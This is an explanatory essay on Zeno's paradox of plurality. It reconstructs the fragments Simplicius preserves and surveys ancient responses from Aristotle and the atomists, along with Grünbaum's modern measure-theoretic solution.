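# Zeno's paradox of plurality: why many things seem to have no size and infinite size

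## Zeno's argument as Simplicius preserves it

Zeno's paradox of plurality is an argument from the fifth century BCE against the belief that more than one thing exists. Zeno (about 490 to 430 BCE) lived in Elea, a Greek city in southern Italy. He was a younger associate of Parmenides, whom most readers have taken to teach that reality is a single unchanging whole. Zeno supposes that there are many things and concludes both that each is so small that it has no size and that each is so large that it is unlimited (in Greek *apeiron*, "without end"). These conclusions cannot both be true. Zeno's book is lost, but parts of the argument survive because Simplicius, a philosopher of the sixth century CE, copied them into his commentary on Aristotle's *Physics* about a thousand years later.

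### The surviving text

*What about Plurality?* (Sattler 2021) explains that Simplicius quoted Zeno to answer earlier commentators who had claimed that Zeno's reasoning ruled out Parmenides' single being as well as the many. He may therefore have copied only what was relevant to that question. Fewer than 200 of Zeno's words survive, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno’s Paradoxes*. Vlastos (1957), in *A Zenonian Argument against Plurality*, estimates that the two quotations from this argument make up roughly three quarters of them.

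In the quotation known as fragment B2 (Simplicius 139.7–15), Zeno argues that a thing without size, thickness or bulk would not exist. Adding it to something else would not make that other thing larger, and removing it would not make the other thing smaller, so what was added or removed would be nothing.

The other quotation is fragment B1 (140.34–141.8). Zeno argues that if a thing exists, it must have some size and thickness, and one part of it must lie beyond another. That part also has size, so it too has a part that lies beyond the rest. The same reasoning repeats without end, because no such part will be the last. Zeno concludes that if there are many things, each is both "so small as not to have size" and large enough to be infinite, in the version printed in the chapter *Zeno of Elea* of *A Presocratics Reader*.

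B2 came before B1 in Zeno's book, despite the numbering. The evidence is in the remarks with which Simplicius connects the fragments. Fairbanks's 1898 translation, *Zeno*, gives the passages in their original order. Before copying B1, Simplicius notes that Zeno had already shown that a thing without size would not exist, which is the conclusion of B2. Just after copying B2, he mentions a still earlier step, in which Zeno had shown that none of the many has size because each of them is "the same as itself and one". This remark is all that remains of the smallness argument, the half of the paradox which concludes that each thing has no size. Vlastos thinks the remark deserves trust even though it is a paraphrase, because Simplicius had Zeno's text at hand and was copying from it a few lines earlier. The other half, the largeness argument, is B1, which concludes that each thing is unlimited.

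### The argument step by step

John Palmer reconstructs the full argument from what Simplicius preserves in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Zeno of Elea* (2008, revised 2025). The steps below follow his reconstruction closely and keep Zeno's order. "Quoted" marks Zeno's own words, "reported" marks Simplicius's paraphrases, and "supplied" marks what modern scholars add to make the other steps follow.

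1. Each of the many is one and the same as itself. (Reported)
2. Whatever has size has distinguishable parts, and whatever has distinguishable parts is not the same as itself throughout, so it is not strictly one. (Supplied)
3. So each of the many has no size. (Reported)
4. A thing without size makes nothing larger by joining it and nothing smaller by leaving it. (Quoted)
5. Whatever makes no such difference is nothing. (Quoted)
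6. So each of the many, if it exists, has some size. (Quoted)
7. Whatever has size has one part that extends beyond another, and since that part has size too, the same holds of it. (Quoted)
8. No part in this series is the last. (Quoted)
9. So each of the many has endlessly many parts, every one of them with some size. (Supplied)
10. The size of a thing is the sum of the sizes of its parts. (Supplied)
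11. Endlessly many sizes, each greater than zero, add up to an infinite size. (Supplied)
12. So each of the many is so large as to be unlimited. (Quoted)

Step 2 is a well-founded guess at the lost smallness argument. Vlastos arrived at much the same step from a fragment of Melissus, another follower of Parmenides, who reasoned that a thing with thickness would have parts and would then no longer be one. Simplicius also passes on the commentator Alexander's report that Zeno argued that a being with size would be divisible, and so would be many. Some older historians, including T. L. Heath, instead derived the smallness conclusion from endless division, which they treated as ending in final pieces of no size. Vlastos objects that Zeno denies in B1 that there is any final piece.

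Step 2 is open to question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a university, which is many students, each of whom is one student and also many cells. What counts as one depends on what somebody is counting, and a person can believe in many things without believing that anything is one in Zeno's strict sense. A related argument, which Vlastos pieces together from ancient reports, contains a reply. A many is made up of ones, so if every candidate for a "one" turns out to be several things, and each of those several more, there are never any ones to make up the many. This reply works only against someone who thinks that counting must end in ultimate units.

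Steps 4 and 5 hold for bodies and little else. Richard McKirahan remarks in his encyclopedia article *Zeno of Elea* that a person who becomes happier does not become larger, though happiness has in a sense been added. So Zeno's target here must be the belief in many *bodies*. Step 5 is also awkward at this point in the argument, because a reader who has just accepted that nothing has size now has to agree that only things with size exist. Vlastos answers that Zeno takes the premise from his opponents, who believed it long before the argument began and have not yet noticed that it contradicts step 3.

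By step 6 Zeno has already reached a contradiction, that each of the many things both has no size and has some size. Vlastos calls the later steps logically superfluous and thinks Zeno added them for show, to get the more startling contrast between no size and infinite size. So even if steps 7 to 12 contain a flaw, anyone who believes in many things must still reject one of the first six steps, most likely step 2 or step 5.

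Step 7 doesn't require physically cutting anything, only that in anything extended one can tell a "here" from a "there". But Calenda (2013), in *Are Zeno's Arguments Unsound Paradoxes?*, denies that B1 concerns parts within a thing. He points out that the fragment contains no word for cutting or dividing, and that the Greek verb for "jut out" suggests movement outward. On his reading, Zeno looks for the edge of a supposed separate thing, finds that being continues without a break beyond any edge he draws, and concludes that the thing is infinitely large. This spares Zeno a bad inference, but it gives him a premise that only a follower of Parmenides would grant, that being has no gaps anywhere. It also fits poorly with Simplicius, who knew more of the book than anyone now does and who explains the endless series in B1 by infinite divisibility.

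### Adding up the parts

On the usual reading, the largeness argument depends on step 11, for which Zeno gives no reason. A one-metre rod is enough to test that step.

The wording of B1 suggests that each step divides only the part that juts out. If we cut the rod in half, set one half aside, and keep dividing the remainder in the same way, the pieces set aside measure 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a metre and so on. After *n* cuts they total 1 − 1/2ⁿ metres. After ten cuts they total 1,023/1,024 of a metre, and a piece just under a millimetre long is left to divide.

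Nobody can finish adding an endless list, so "the sum of all the pieces" has no meaning until someone defines it. Mathematicians define it as the limit of the running totals. A number is the limit if, for any margin greater than zero, the running totals eventually come within that margin of the number and stay there. For the rod, the limit is 1 metre. After twenty cuts the total is within a millionth of a metre of it, and every later total is closer still. So 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Step 11 is therefore false, because these endlessly many lengths are all greater than zero and their sum is one metre.

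Vlastos doubts that Zeno went wrong for lack of arithmetic. Had Zeno set aside three quarters each time, he would have found totals of 15/16 after two cuts and 63/64 after three, always short of the whole. He could have seen even from a rough drawing that pieces which lie inside the rod and do not overlap can never add up to more than the rod. Vlastos suspects a hidden assumption that the pieces include a smallest one. If they did, step 11 would be true. Endlessly many pieces of at least a millimetre each would pass one metre by the 1,001st piece, and eventually any other length. But since the pieces keep shrinking, the smallest would also be the last, and Zeno has just said that there is no last piece.

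Vlastos admits that no text proves this diagnosis, but he shows how easily people made the mistake. Epicurus made it more than a century later. So did Simplicius, although he could explain Aristotle's account of a series whose terms shrink in a constant ratio without ever using up a finite quantity. Zeno's contemporary Anaxagoras, who insisted that among small things there is no smallest but always a smaller, avoided it.

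A second way to divide the rod is to halve every piece in each round. One round gives two pieces of half a metre, two rounds give four pieces of a quarter of a metre, and ten rounds give 1,024 pieces of 1/1,024 metre. The total length is still one metre after any number of rounds, because n rounds give 2ⁿ pieces, each 1/2ⁿ metre long.

In this second procedure, every round leaves a finite number of equal pieces, and no round is the last. Whatever length one proposes for the supposed final pieces, a later round has shorter ones. Half a millimetre, for instance, is already too long by the eleventh round. The infinite conclusion is more tempting here because the pieces in each round are equal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno’s Paradoxes*, Nick Huggett describes how one pictures the outcome of all the rounds together as an infinity of equal pieces, each with some length. Such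 a collection would be infinitely long, but no round produces it. A separate ancient argument considers what would be left if the halving could somehow be complete. The second procedure also fits the text less well, since in B1 Zeno follows one part at a time and leaves its neighbour alone.

Still, Huggett thinks that Zeno's critics often prove too little. Someone who believes in many things has to show that the sum of the parts is finite, not just that it might be. That requires a general theory of infinite sums, because intuition is unreliable here. For example, grouping the terms of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … in pairs gives (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, which is 0. But leaving the first 1 outside and grouping the rest gives 1 − (1 − 1 + 1 − …), which is 1 − 0, or 1. Two natural ways of adding the same series thus imply that 0 = 1. In the theory that Augustin-Louis Cauchy worked out in the nineteenth century,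 this series has no sum, because its running totals go 1, 0, 1, 0 without settling near any number. A series can also lack a finite sum even if its terms shrink towards zero. The terms of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … do so, yet their running total eventually passes every bound.

How much this helps Zeno depends on what he has to prove. He claims that a contradiction follows from there being many things, and one consistent case in which it does not follow defeats that claim. Vlastos notes that nothing in Zeno's premises forbids a finite thing whose parts shrink in a constant ratio, and the metre rod is such a thing. Its parts also do not behave like 1 − 1 + 1 − 1, because none of them is negative and their total can never exceed the rod. But this appeal to the rod assumes that it has a definite finite length. A critic who wants to assign lengths to endless collections in general, and to know that the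 assignments never conflict, needs what Huggett asks for, which no Greek had.

### What "unlimited" means

The inference looks much better if Zeno did not use "unlimited" to mean infinite in size. In *Zeno of Elea*, McKirahan takes the word to mean endless in parts, so even a small body is large enough to have infinitely many of them. On this reading, the argument omits steps 10 and 11, and its conclusion follows validly from step 9. Zeno has then exposed a difficulty about whether such a division could ever be complete.

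This reading gives Zeno a weaker conclusion. Calenda complains that it comes close to the trivial claim that a thing divided into infinitely many parts has infinitely many parts. The reading also fits the text poorly, because both halves of the argument seem to concern size. Simplicius introduces the argument as one about things unlimited *in magnitude*, and "so large as to be unlimited" parallels "so small as to have no size". Most scholars take both halves to be about size and accept that Zeno made a mistake. In 1942 Hermann Fränkel tried another way of clearing Zeno of the mistake, suggesting that *apeiron* could mean "indeterminate", but Vlastos knew of no classical text in which the word means that a size or number is indeterminate.

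McKirahan's version preserves the paradox, because a body with endlessly many extended parts has some size, and this contradicts the smallness argument as surely as infinite size would. Brémond (2024) observes in *Melissus’ and Zeno’s Deductive Speech* that Zeno uses the endless series in B1 to build one side of a contradiction and does not treat the series as absurd in itself.

### Whom Zeno was arguing against

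Plato gives the oldest account of Zeno's purpose. In his dialogue *Parmenides*, the young Socrates hears Zeno read from his book and accuses him of disguising Parmenides' claim that all is one as the claim that there are not many things. Zeno corrects him, explaining that he wrote the book to defend Parmenides against people who mocked the absurd consequences of his doctrine, and to retaliate by showing that their own belief in many things has even more absurd consequences.

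Palmer has two doubts about how historians use this scene. First, they tend to adopt Socrates' suspicion that Zeno was arguing that only one thing exists, and to overlook the reply in which Plato has Zeno reject it. Palmer thinks Jonathan Barnes's remark that "Zeno mocked the mockers" captures the attitude in that reply well. Second, the conversation is fiction, and nobody can now verify that the real Zeno ever faced such critics. Solmsen had already written in *The Tradition about Zeno of Elea Re-Examined* (1969) that confidence in Plato's testimony "involves an act of faith". Sattler, however, accepts that Zeno was supporting Parmenides, as Simplicius did. McKirahan follows Plato in his encyclopedia article but, according to Sattler, has since come to think Plato untrustworthy on this point.

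The fragments do not settle what Zeno meant to prove. As Brémond notes, Zeno never writes that his results are impossible. He also never concludes that there is only one thing. Eudemus, a pupil of Aristotle, even thought that Zeno had argued against the one, since by the reasoning of B2 a one without size would be nothing. Simplicius answered that this reasoning applies only to the kind of "one" that believers in many things presuppose.

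Another theory, which Paul Tannery proposed in the 1880s, is that Zeno was attacking the Pythagoreans, who supposedly built the world out of units that were indivisible like points yet had size like bodies. Matson (1982), in *Eleatic Motions*, also held that Zeno meant to show that Pythagorean philosophy was incoherent. There is little evidence for the theory. Vlastos found no such units in either fragment, and he traced the ancient passages that do mention points to Aristotle's own comments on Zeno. Palmer adds that the Pythagorean philosophy of limit and the unlimited goes back only as far as Philolaus, who was much younger than Zeno.

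Huggett reports that most scholars today think Zeno was attacking common sense. The premises suit that target, since nearly everyone believes that there are separate bodies, that adding one body to another makes something bigger, and that a body has one side here and another there. How well the argument works also depends on the opponent, because, as Huggett points out, opponents can reject any assumption they do not hold and still believe that there are many things. People with common-sense views can give up steps 2 and 11 with little difficulty. Someone who believes in units that are both extended and strictly indivisible would have more trouble, because step 7 gives every extended thing parts.

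## Ancient answers: smallest bodies, or division without end

In the fourth century BCE, Aristotle set out a sharper version of Zeno's problem in *On Generation and Corruption* (316a15–34). It concerns complete division, in which a thing is supposedly divided everywhere it is divisible, so that nothing divisible is left. This version does not rely on Zeno's faulty inference from endless parts to infinite size. Aristotle does not name Zeno, but Simplicius credits Zeno with the argument, as Huggett notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

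### What complete division would leave

Suppose that a body is divisible "through and through", meaning at every place in it. If division at all these places is possible, Aristotle reasons, then we may suppose that it has happened. The cuts need not have happened at the same time, and it does not matter that nobody could actually make them. There are three things that might remain:

- Something with size. Then the body still contains something undivided, so the division was not complete.
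- Nothing. Then the body consists of nothing and is only an appearance.
- Points, which have no size. Then the body consists of points, and these cannot give it any size.

Aristotle says that a body made of points would have no size, and he gives a reason in the next sentence, although Huggett writes that he does not explain the claim. If we cut a rod in the middle, each half has its own end point at the cut. If we push the halves back together, the two end points coincide, and the rod is as long as before. So the points added nothing to its length. Aristotle infers that all the points together would add nothing either. Modern mathematicians, who treat a line as a set of points, do not accept this further step.

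Aristotle also considers whether we can avoid the paradox by supposing that something escapes the division. If a little material escapes, like sawdust, it is also a body, so the same question arises about it. If what escapes is a form or quality that the points had, things with size would still consist of things without size, which Aristotle finds just as paradoxical.

Huggett shows that endless halving would not divide a rod into separate points, because two different sequences of pieces can lead to the same point. On a one-metre rod marked from 0 to 1, if we take the left half and then the right half of each successive piece, the pieces run from 0 to 1/2, from 1/4 to 1/2, from 3/8 to 1/2 and so on. The only point in all of them is 1/2. If we take the right half first and the left half every time after that, the pieces run from 1/2 to 1, from 1/2 to 3/4, from 1/2 to 5/8 and so on, and again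 they share only 1/2. Aristotle's version avoids this difficulty because he allows division "by any method whatever".

### Division stops

One response is to deny that bodies are divisible everywhere. In the fifth century BCE, Leucippus and Democritus held that everything consists of atoms, indivisible bodies moving in empty space. According to Aristotle, the argument from complete division seems to have convinced Democritus.

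Atomism blocks both halves of Zeno's paradox by rejecting a premise in each. On the usual reconstruction, the smallness argument depends on the premise that whatever has size has parts and so is not strictly one. An atomist replies that an atom has size and is still one thing. The largeness argument depends on the premise that no part is the last. For an atomist, dividing a body ends with a finite number of atoms, whose sizes add up to a finite total. If atoms were a thousandth of a millimetre long, a one-metre row would contain a million of them.

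Aristotle writes in the *Physics* (187a1–3) that some thinkers "gave in" to two arguments. They answered Parmenides' argument that all is one by saying that what is not does exist, and the argument from dichotomy (division in two) by positing indivisible magnitudes.

Scholars disagree about whom he meant. Sattler reports that the ancient commentators Alexander and Porphyry, and more recently David Furley and David Sedley, took him to mean members of Plato's school, the Academy. Simplicius seems to agree, since he brings in Xenocrates, a later head of the Academy, who believed in indivisible lines. Stephen Makin thinks that Aristotle meant Leucippus and Democritus. Both groups fit the remark about what is not, because Plato argued that what is not in some way is, and the atomists said something similar about empty space. *On Generation and Corruption* slightly favours Makin's view. Aristotle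 links Democritus there with the argument from complete division, but says that the Platonists had another reason for indivisible magnitudes, that otherwise the ideal Triangle would be more than one.

Positing smallest bodies answers Zeno only if those bodies have no parts at all. An atom that is merely too hard to cut is not enough, because his argument requires only that one part of a thing lies beyond another. If an atom has a left half and a right half, each half has halves too, and so on without end.

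Epicurus (341–270 BCE), who revived atomism, tried to meet this difficulty in his *Letter to Herodotus* (56–59) by denying that any finite body has an unlimited number of parts, however small. He argues that endless subdivision would make everything too weak, so that things would crumble away to nothing. He also argues that the parts must have some size, and he could not conceive how infinitely many of them could make up something finite. He therefore accepts Zeno's inference from infinitely many parts to infinite size, but avoids the conclusion by denying that there are infinitely many parts.

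Epicurus's argument from size makes the mistake that Vlastos suspects in Zeno. It works only if there is a smallest size, which is what Epicurus is trying to prove. The argument is therefore circular, though its conclusion could still be true.

Epicurus holds that each atom contains a finite number of smallest parts, though nothing can break the atom up into them. The obvious objection is that anything with size seems to have a left half and a right half. Epicurus answers by comparing a smallest part with the smallest speck the eye can see. The speck has some extension, but we cannot distinguish parts in it. When we think we have picked out one part on this side and another on that side, we are looking at a second speck of the same size next to the first. He holds that the smallest parts of an atom are like this too, only much smaller.

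The comparison shows that we can see something as extended without seeing parts in it, but it doesn't show that anything extended lacks parts, since a magnifying glass would reveal parts in the speck. It is also unclear how minimal parts could lie side by side. Aristotle had argued in the *Physics* that two things without parts have no edges, so they could touch only whole to whole and could not form something with parts in different places. Epicurus says that we see the specks one after another and not in the same place, but this describes how they look without explaining how things without edges can lie side by side.

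Even so, smallest parts remain a serious option. *Do Simple Infinitesimal Parts Solve Zeno's Paradox of Measure?* (2023) develops a theory of infinitesimal parts, which are larger than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number, and concludes that it compares poorly with the older theory of atoms with finite size. With finite atoms, every region has some size, and the size of a whole is always the sum of the sizes of its separate parts. The drawback is that some regions of finite size cannot be divided.

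### Division never ends

Aristotle thinks indivisible magnitudes lead to consequences as impossible as those of complete division. He holds that bodies are divisible everywhere, but in a sense that does not allow complete division (317a). We can cut a line at any point, but it does not follow that we can cut it at every point at once. Similarly, any ticket in a raffle with one prize can win, but they cannot all win.

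His reason is that no point is next to another. The points at 0.5 and 0.51 metres along a rod have another between them at 0.505, and the same is true of any two points, however close. Aristotle says that if the rod were divisible everywhere at once, it would be divisible at its centre and also at the point immediately next to it, but no such point exists.

This reason is not enough by itself, because someone who believes in complete division can agree that no point has a neighbour and still suppose that there is a cut at each point. Aristotle also argues that if division everywhere at once were possible, it might actually happen, and then only points or nothing would be left. He thinks a body cannot come from either, so he concludes that such division is impossible.

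Democritus could accept that conclusion, but Aristotle denies that it requires a smallest body. Every actual division leaves pieces with some size, and each piece can be divided again. The pieces can therefore keep getting smaller without any being the smallest possible.

In *Physics* III.6, Aristotle says that a magnitude is infinite by division only potentially, meaning that the division can always go further but never finishes. He warns that "potentially" has an unusual meaning here. Something that is potentially a statue may one day become one, but a line that is potentially infinite by division will never be actually infinite. He compares the infinite to a day or a sporting contest, which happens one part after another.

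On the usual reading, Aristotle answers Zeno's claim that a body has endlessly many parts. He accepts that Zeno can repeat his reasoning about each new part for as long as he likes, but denies that the body already contains infinitely many actual parts whose sizes we have to add up.

Aristotle also observes in *Physics* 206b that if we keep taking parts of a finite thing in a constant ratio, we never use up the whole, but if we keep taking equal parts, we do, however small they are. If we remove ten centimetres from a metre rod each time, nothing is left after ten removals. If we instead remove a tenth of what is left each time, about 35 centimetres remain after ten removals, and there is always something left to divide.

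The commentators Themistius and Simplicius nevertheless thought that Aristotle agreed with Zeno that infinitely many things with size must together be infinitely large. In *Zeno Beach*, Jacob Rosen argues that they were wrong. He imagines a beach with one grain of sand the size of a poppy seed, another half that size, another a quarter of that size, and so on without end. Zeno's inference would make this beach infinitely large.

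Rosen finds two places where Aristotle infers an infinite total from infinitely many parts, and in both he first makes sure that the parts cannot shrink without limit. In one, he attacks Anaxagoras's view that every kind of stuff contains every other kind. He first argues that flesh has a smallest possible size. He then argues that if we could extract flesh from water forever, a finite amount of water would contain infinitely many equal portions of flesh, which is impossible. In the other, about an infinite chain of things that move one another, he assumes that every motion in the chain is at least as great as the first. He would need neither precaution if every infinite collection of sizes had an infinite total. Rosen also cites Aristotle's remark in *On Sense and Sensibles* that a continuous thing divides into infinitely many unequal parts but only finitely many equal ones.

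This evidence is strong. If Rosen is right, Aristotle needed the potential infinite to solve the problem that a completely divided body would have no size, not to keep bodies from being infinitely large.

### Aristotle's comment on Zeno

Aristotle comments directly on Zeno's premise about adding and removing in only one passage, *Metaphysics* 1001b7–18, which Sattler examines. He replies that the premise assumes everything that exists is a body. A line makes another line longer when added to its end, but not when laid on top of it. A point never adds any size, but adding one point to two makes three, so an indivisible thing can increase the number of things without increasing their size. Aristotle therefore says that Zeno argues "crudely".

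Sattler observes that Aristotle does not consider Zeno's opponents, who may themselves have had only bodies in mind. Aristotle recognises that his reply also leaves the harder problem open. He immediately asks how a magnitude could come from one or many such indivisible things, but does not answer there. In *On Generation and Corruption*, he answers that it could not, and that bodies do not consist of points.

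Aristotle says oddly little about plurality, given that he discusses Zeno's paradoxes of motion at length. Sattler's explanation is that he wanted to establish a science of nature, so he had to show that motion and place make sense. Every science takes for granted that there are many things, and he left questions about that to metaphysics. He also seems to have thought that earlier philosophers had dealt with the question well enough. Empedocles had explained plurality by strife, which separates the elements, Anaxagoras by a mind that divides an original mixture, and the atomists by empty space between atoms. Aristotle begins with many substances, each distinguished from the others by its essence.

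This explains why Aristotle rarely mentions Zeno in connection with plurality, but it may not explain how much attention he gave to the problem. If Simplicius is right that the argument from complete division is Zeno's, Aristotle discussed one of Zeno's arguments against plurality at length without naming him. He did so in a work on nature because he thought that whether smallest bodies exist makes a great difference to how things come into being and change.

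### Is the potential infinite clear enough?

Huggett objects that Aristotle's answer needs a clear distinction between potential and actual infinities, and that nobody ever fully achieved one. In his discussion of motion, Aristotle says that a runner makes the halfway point of a course actual only by stopping there. Huggett finds it unclear why only stopping would do this. Even if Aristotle is right about runners, a rod that nobody runs along needs a different test for when its points are actual.

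Huggett also asks how the distinction helps with infinite sums, since we could potentially add 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which has no finite total. Aristotle has a partial reply in *Physics* III.7, where he says that a continuous thing can be divided without end but that size cannot increase without limit. In his finite universe, adding equal lengths would eventually use up all the room, while dividing one length never requires more room. This reply depends on his physics and is not a general theory of sums.

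The complaint about clarity is harder to answer. In *Aristotle's Actual Infinities*, Rosen describes a disagreement about what potential parts are. Some scholars think an undivided rod has no parts, only the possibility of division. Others think the parts exist, but in a special, potential way. Ursula Coope objects to the second view. If every possible part is there for us to identify, she argues, then there are actually infinitely many of them, whatever we call their way of existing. The first view avoids this problem, but it implies that an undivided rod has no left half, which is hard to believe.

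It is also unclear what process the potential infinite could be. Nobody lives long enough to divide a rod forever, and Aristotle holds that any eternal process must be cyclical, which endless division is not. Coope suggests that an endless division can be under way even if it can never be completed, much as someone can be knitting a sweater they never finish. Rosen replies that Aristotle rules this out by saying that what cannot have come to be cannot be coming to be.

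Rosen's solution is that Aristotle never denied that there could be infinitely many things. Aristotle does say that there is no infinite number, but he defines a number as a plurality that we can measure by counting units, so a plurality could still be too large to have a number. Rosen also argues that "infinite by division" means infinitely small, because its opposite, "infinite by addition", means infinitely large. If so, Aristotle denies only that any magnitude is infinitely small. This would explain why he offers no argument, since Greek mathematicians already took that for granted. Aristotle also says elsewhere that whatever changes has already changed infinitely many times, and he never criticises Democritus simply for believing in infinitely many atoms.

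Some passages fit this reading less easily. Aristotle writes that the infinity of number does not persist but comes into being, which sounds like a process that never finishes. Rosen suggests that Aristotle is describing the order of a sequence whose members may all exist together, as we might say that a series "goes on" forever. He admits that this proposal is vague and that it makes Aristotle's comparison of the infinite to a day or a contest rather loose. He claims to show only that the *Physics* does not rule out infinitely many things, not that Aristotle believed in them.

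On Rosen's reading, a rod could have actual divisions at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of its length and so on without end, with a stretch of some size always lying between one division and the next. Aristotle would have to deny only that a rod could have divisions everywhere. His answer to Zeno then depends less on the obscure idea of a potential infinite, but it still depends on a premise he shares with Democritus, that points could never make up a length.

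## Grünbaum's answer from measure theory and Clark's summary of it

Modern geometry accepts that points can make up a length, which Aristotle and Democritus both rejected. Analytic geometry gives every point on a line a numerical coordinate and treats a segment as the set of all the points from one end to the other, each with length zero. The American philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum set out to show that this description is consistent. Grünbaum (1952), in *A Consistent Conception of The Extended Linear Continuum as an Aggregate of Unextended Elements*, developed part of his Yale dissertation. He returned to the problem in chapter 3 of *Modern Science and Zeno's Paradoxes* (1967) and again in *Philosophical Problems of Space and Time* (1973). Chen (2023), who developed the theory of infinitesimal parts, calls his answer the standard solution. Ehrlich (2014), in *An Essay in Honor of Adolf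 Grünbaum’s Ninetieth Birthday*, also calls it that but proposes a different solution.

Salmon (1975), in *Space, Time, and Motion*, presents the problem as a dilemma about the ultimate parts of a line. If these parts have some positive size, the line is infinitely long. They could hardly get smaller and smaller so as to give a finite total, because a larger part could be divided further and so would not be ultimate. If the parts have no size, the line seems to have no length either, since adding zeros gives zero. Grünbaum's answer addresses this second case and depends on how many zeros are added.

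### More points than any list can hold

An infinite collection is countable if all its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The fractions between 0 and 1 are countable, even though there is another fraction between any two of them. Listing them by denominator gives 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on, and every fraction eventually appears.

The points of a segment are uncountable, as Georg Cantor showed in the late nineteenth century with his diagonal proof. Suppose someone claims to have listed every number between 0 and 1 as an endless decimal, and the list begins like this:

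1. 0.5000…
2. 0.3333…
3. 0.1415…
4. 0.7182…

The first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second, and so on form a diagonal that begins 5, 3, 1, 2. We can build a new number by writing 4 wherever the diagonal has a 5, and 5 everywhere else. The new number begins 0.4555. It differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it is not on the list. Adding it to the list would not help, because the same method would then produce another missing number.

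Some numbers can be written as decimals in two ways. For example, 0.5000… and 0.4999… are the same number. Only decimals that end in repeating 0s or 9s have a second form, so the new number, which contains only 4s and 5s, has only one. If we apply the recipe to the list of fractions, we get a number that is not a fraction.

### How lengths add

Measure theory is the branch of mathematics that assigns lengths, areas and volumes to sets of points. It gives the interval from *a* to *b* the length *b* − *a*. A single point is the interval from *a* to *a*, so its length is *a* − *a*, or zero. Because points have zero length, removing an interval's end points doesn't change its length.

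Lengths of separate parts add up. An interval from *a* to *b* and another from *b* to *c* have a total length of (*b* − *a*) + (*c* − *b*) = *c* − *a*, the length of the whole. Repeating this step lets us add any finite number of parts. For an endless list of parts, mathematicians use a further rule, countable additivity, which makes the length of the whole equal to the limit of the running totals. Norton stresses in *Additive Measures* that this rule is an extra assumption, because adding two parts at a time never gets to the end of an endless list. Without the rule, it would be odd but not contradictory to say that intervals of length 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on make up a whole of length 2.

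Countable additivity lets us work out how much of the interval from 0 to 1 the fractions take up. Each fraction is a point of length zero, and the fractions can be put in a list. The running totals of their lengths are all 0, so their total length is 0.

We can check this without adding any zeros. On a rod one metre long, we can lay a strip half a millimetre long over the first fraction on the list, a strip a quarter of a millimetre long over the second, and so on, halving the strip each time. Together the strips cover every fraction and take up at most one millimetre. Starting with a shorter strip can bring the total below any length we like, so the fractions together cannot have a positive length.

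But the whole interval has length 1 − 0 = 1, so the numbers in it that are not fractions, such as the square root of 1/2, must account for all of its length.

### Why the zeros need not add up to zero

To conclude that the segment has no length, Zeno needs a rule for adding the zero lengths of its points to get zero for the whole. Ordinary addition provides one for finitely many points, and countable additivity provides one for points that can be put in a list. Neither applies to all the points of a segment, since every list leaves some of them out. Standard measure theory has no rule for adding uncountably many lengths, and Norton considers this the most important fact for resolving the paradox.

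No such rule could give the lengths of segments, so mathematicians aren't withholding one just to avoid embarrassment. The segment from 0 to 2 is twice as long as the segment from 0 to 1, but each number *x* in the shorter segment can be paired with 2*x* in the longer one. For example, 0.3 goes with 0.6, and 0.75 goes with 1.5. Every point in either segment has exactly one partner in the other, so the two segments have equally many points. The pairing also keeps the points in the same order.

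Salmon shows with a diagram of straight lines through a single point that the same holds for any two segments, whatever their lengths. If we leave out the end points, it even holds for a segment and an infinitely long line. A rule for adding up the lengths of points would therefore start from the same number of zeros in the same order each time, but would have to give 1 for one segment and 2 for another. Adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same sum. For example, 2, 3 and 5 always make 10, and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … always makes 1.

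Salmon grants that one could probably define an operation that gives zero for any number of zeros, even uncountably many. But the result of that operation would not be the length of a segment. As Huggett explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a segment in modern geometry is an uncountable set of points together with a function that fixes how far apart any two of them are. The segment's length comes from this function. We can find the length by adding the segment's halves or quarters, but not by adding its points.

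The argument shows that a line made of points involves no contradiction of the kind Zeno alleged, but it does not show that physical space is made of points. Salmon leaves that question to physics. In *Is a space interval a set of infinite points?*, Fano and Graziani (2017) give further arguments for the standard view, but they too defend only the claim that a segment of space *could* consist of points.

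### A line with too few points

Both halves of Zeno's dilemma would hold if a line had only countably many points. If the line consisted only of the fractions, for example, there would still be a point between any two points, and nobody could see a gap. But countable additivity would give every segment a length of zero if each point had zero length. Giving every point the same positive length, however tiny, would instead make every segment infinitely long.

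Adding a few more kinds of number would not be enough either. The mathematician Richard Dedekind had suggested that nobody doing Euclid's geometry would notice if space contained only points with algebraic coordinates. Algebraic numbers are those that solve equations with whole-number coefficients, including all the fractions and the square root of 2. Grünbaum objected that there are still only countably many such points, so a segment made of them would have both a positive length and no length.

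A line made up only of fractions could have a positive length if we gave up countable additivity, which, as Norton notes, logic does not force us to accept. The fractions between *a* and *b* could then have a total length of *b* − *a*, although each had length zero. But countable additivity also guarantees that half a rod, a quarter of it, an eighth and so on add up to the whole rod, so giving it up to answer the argument about points would weaken the usual reply to the largeness argument.

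### Length and the choice of a standard

Grünbaum (1973), in *Spatial and temporal congruence in physics*, also argued that a stretch of continuous space has no definite length apart from some standard of measurement. On this view, when we compare two separate intervals with a measuring rod and find them equal, we don't discover that they were equal all along. They are equal only in relation to the rod.

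His reason was that nothing inside an interval seems able to fix its length. All intervals have equally many points in the same order, and the points are all alike. Grünbaum called such a continuum "metrically amorphous". As Salmon explains, it matters that the points are alike. Colours also form a continuous series, but each hue differs in itself from the others, so that series is not amorphous in this sense.

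Salmon illustrates the freedom this leaves with points A, B, C and D, which lie on a line in that order. If we give them the coordinates 0, 1, 2 and 3, AB and CD are both 1 unit long. If we give them the coordinates 0, 1, 4 and 9, the order is the same, but AB is 1 unit long and CD is 5. Suppose a rod fits exactly between A and B and, when we move it, exactly between C and D. The rod has kept its length on the first assignment but has become five times as long on the second. Salmon regards these as equally correct descriptions of the same facts.

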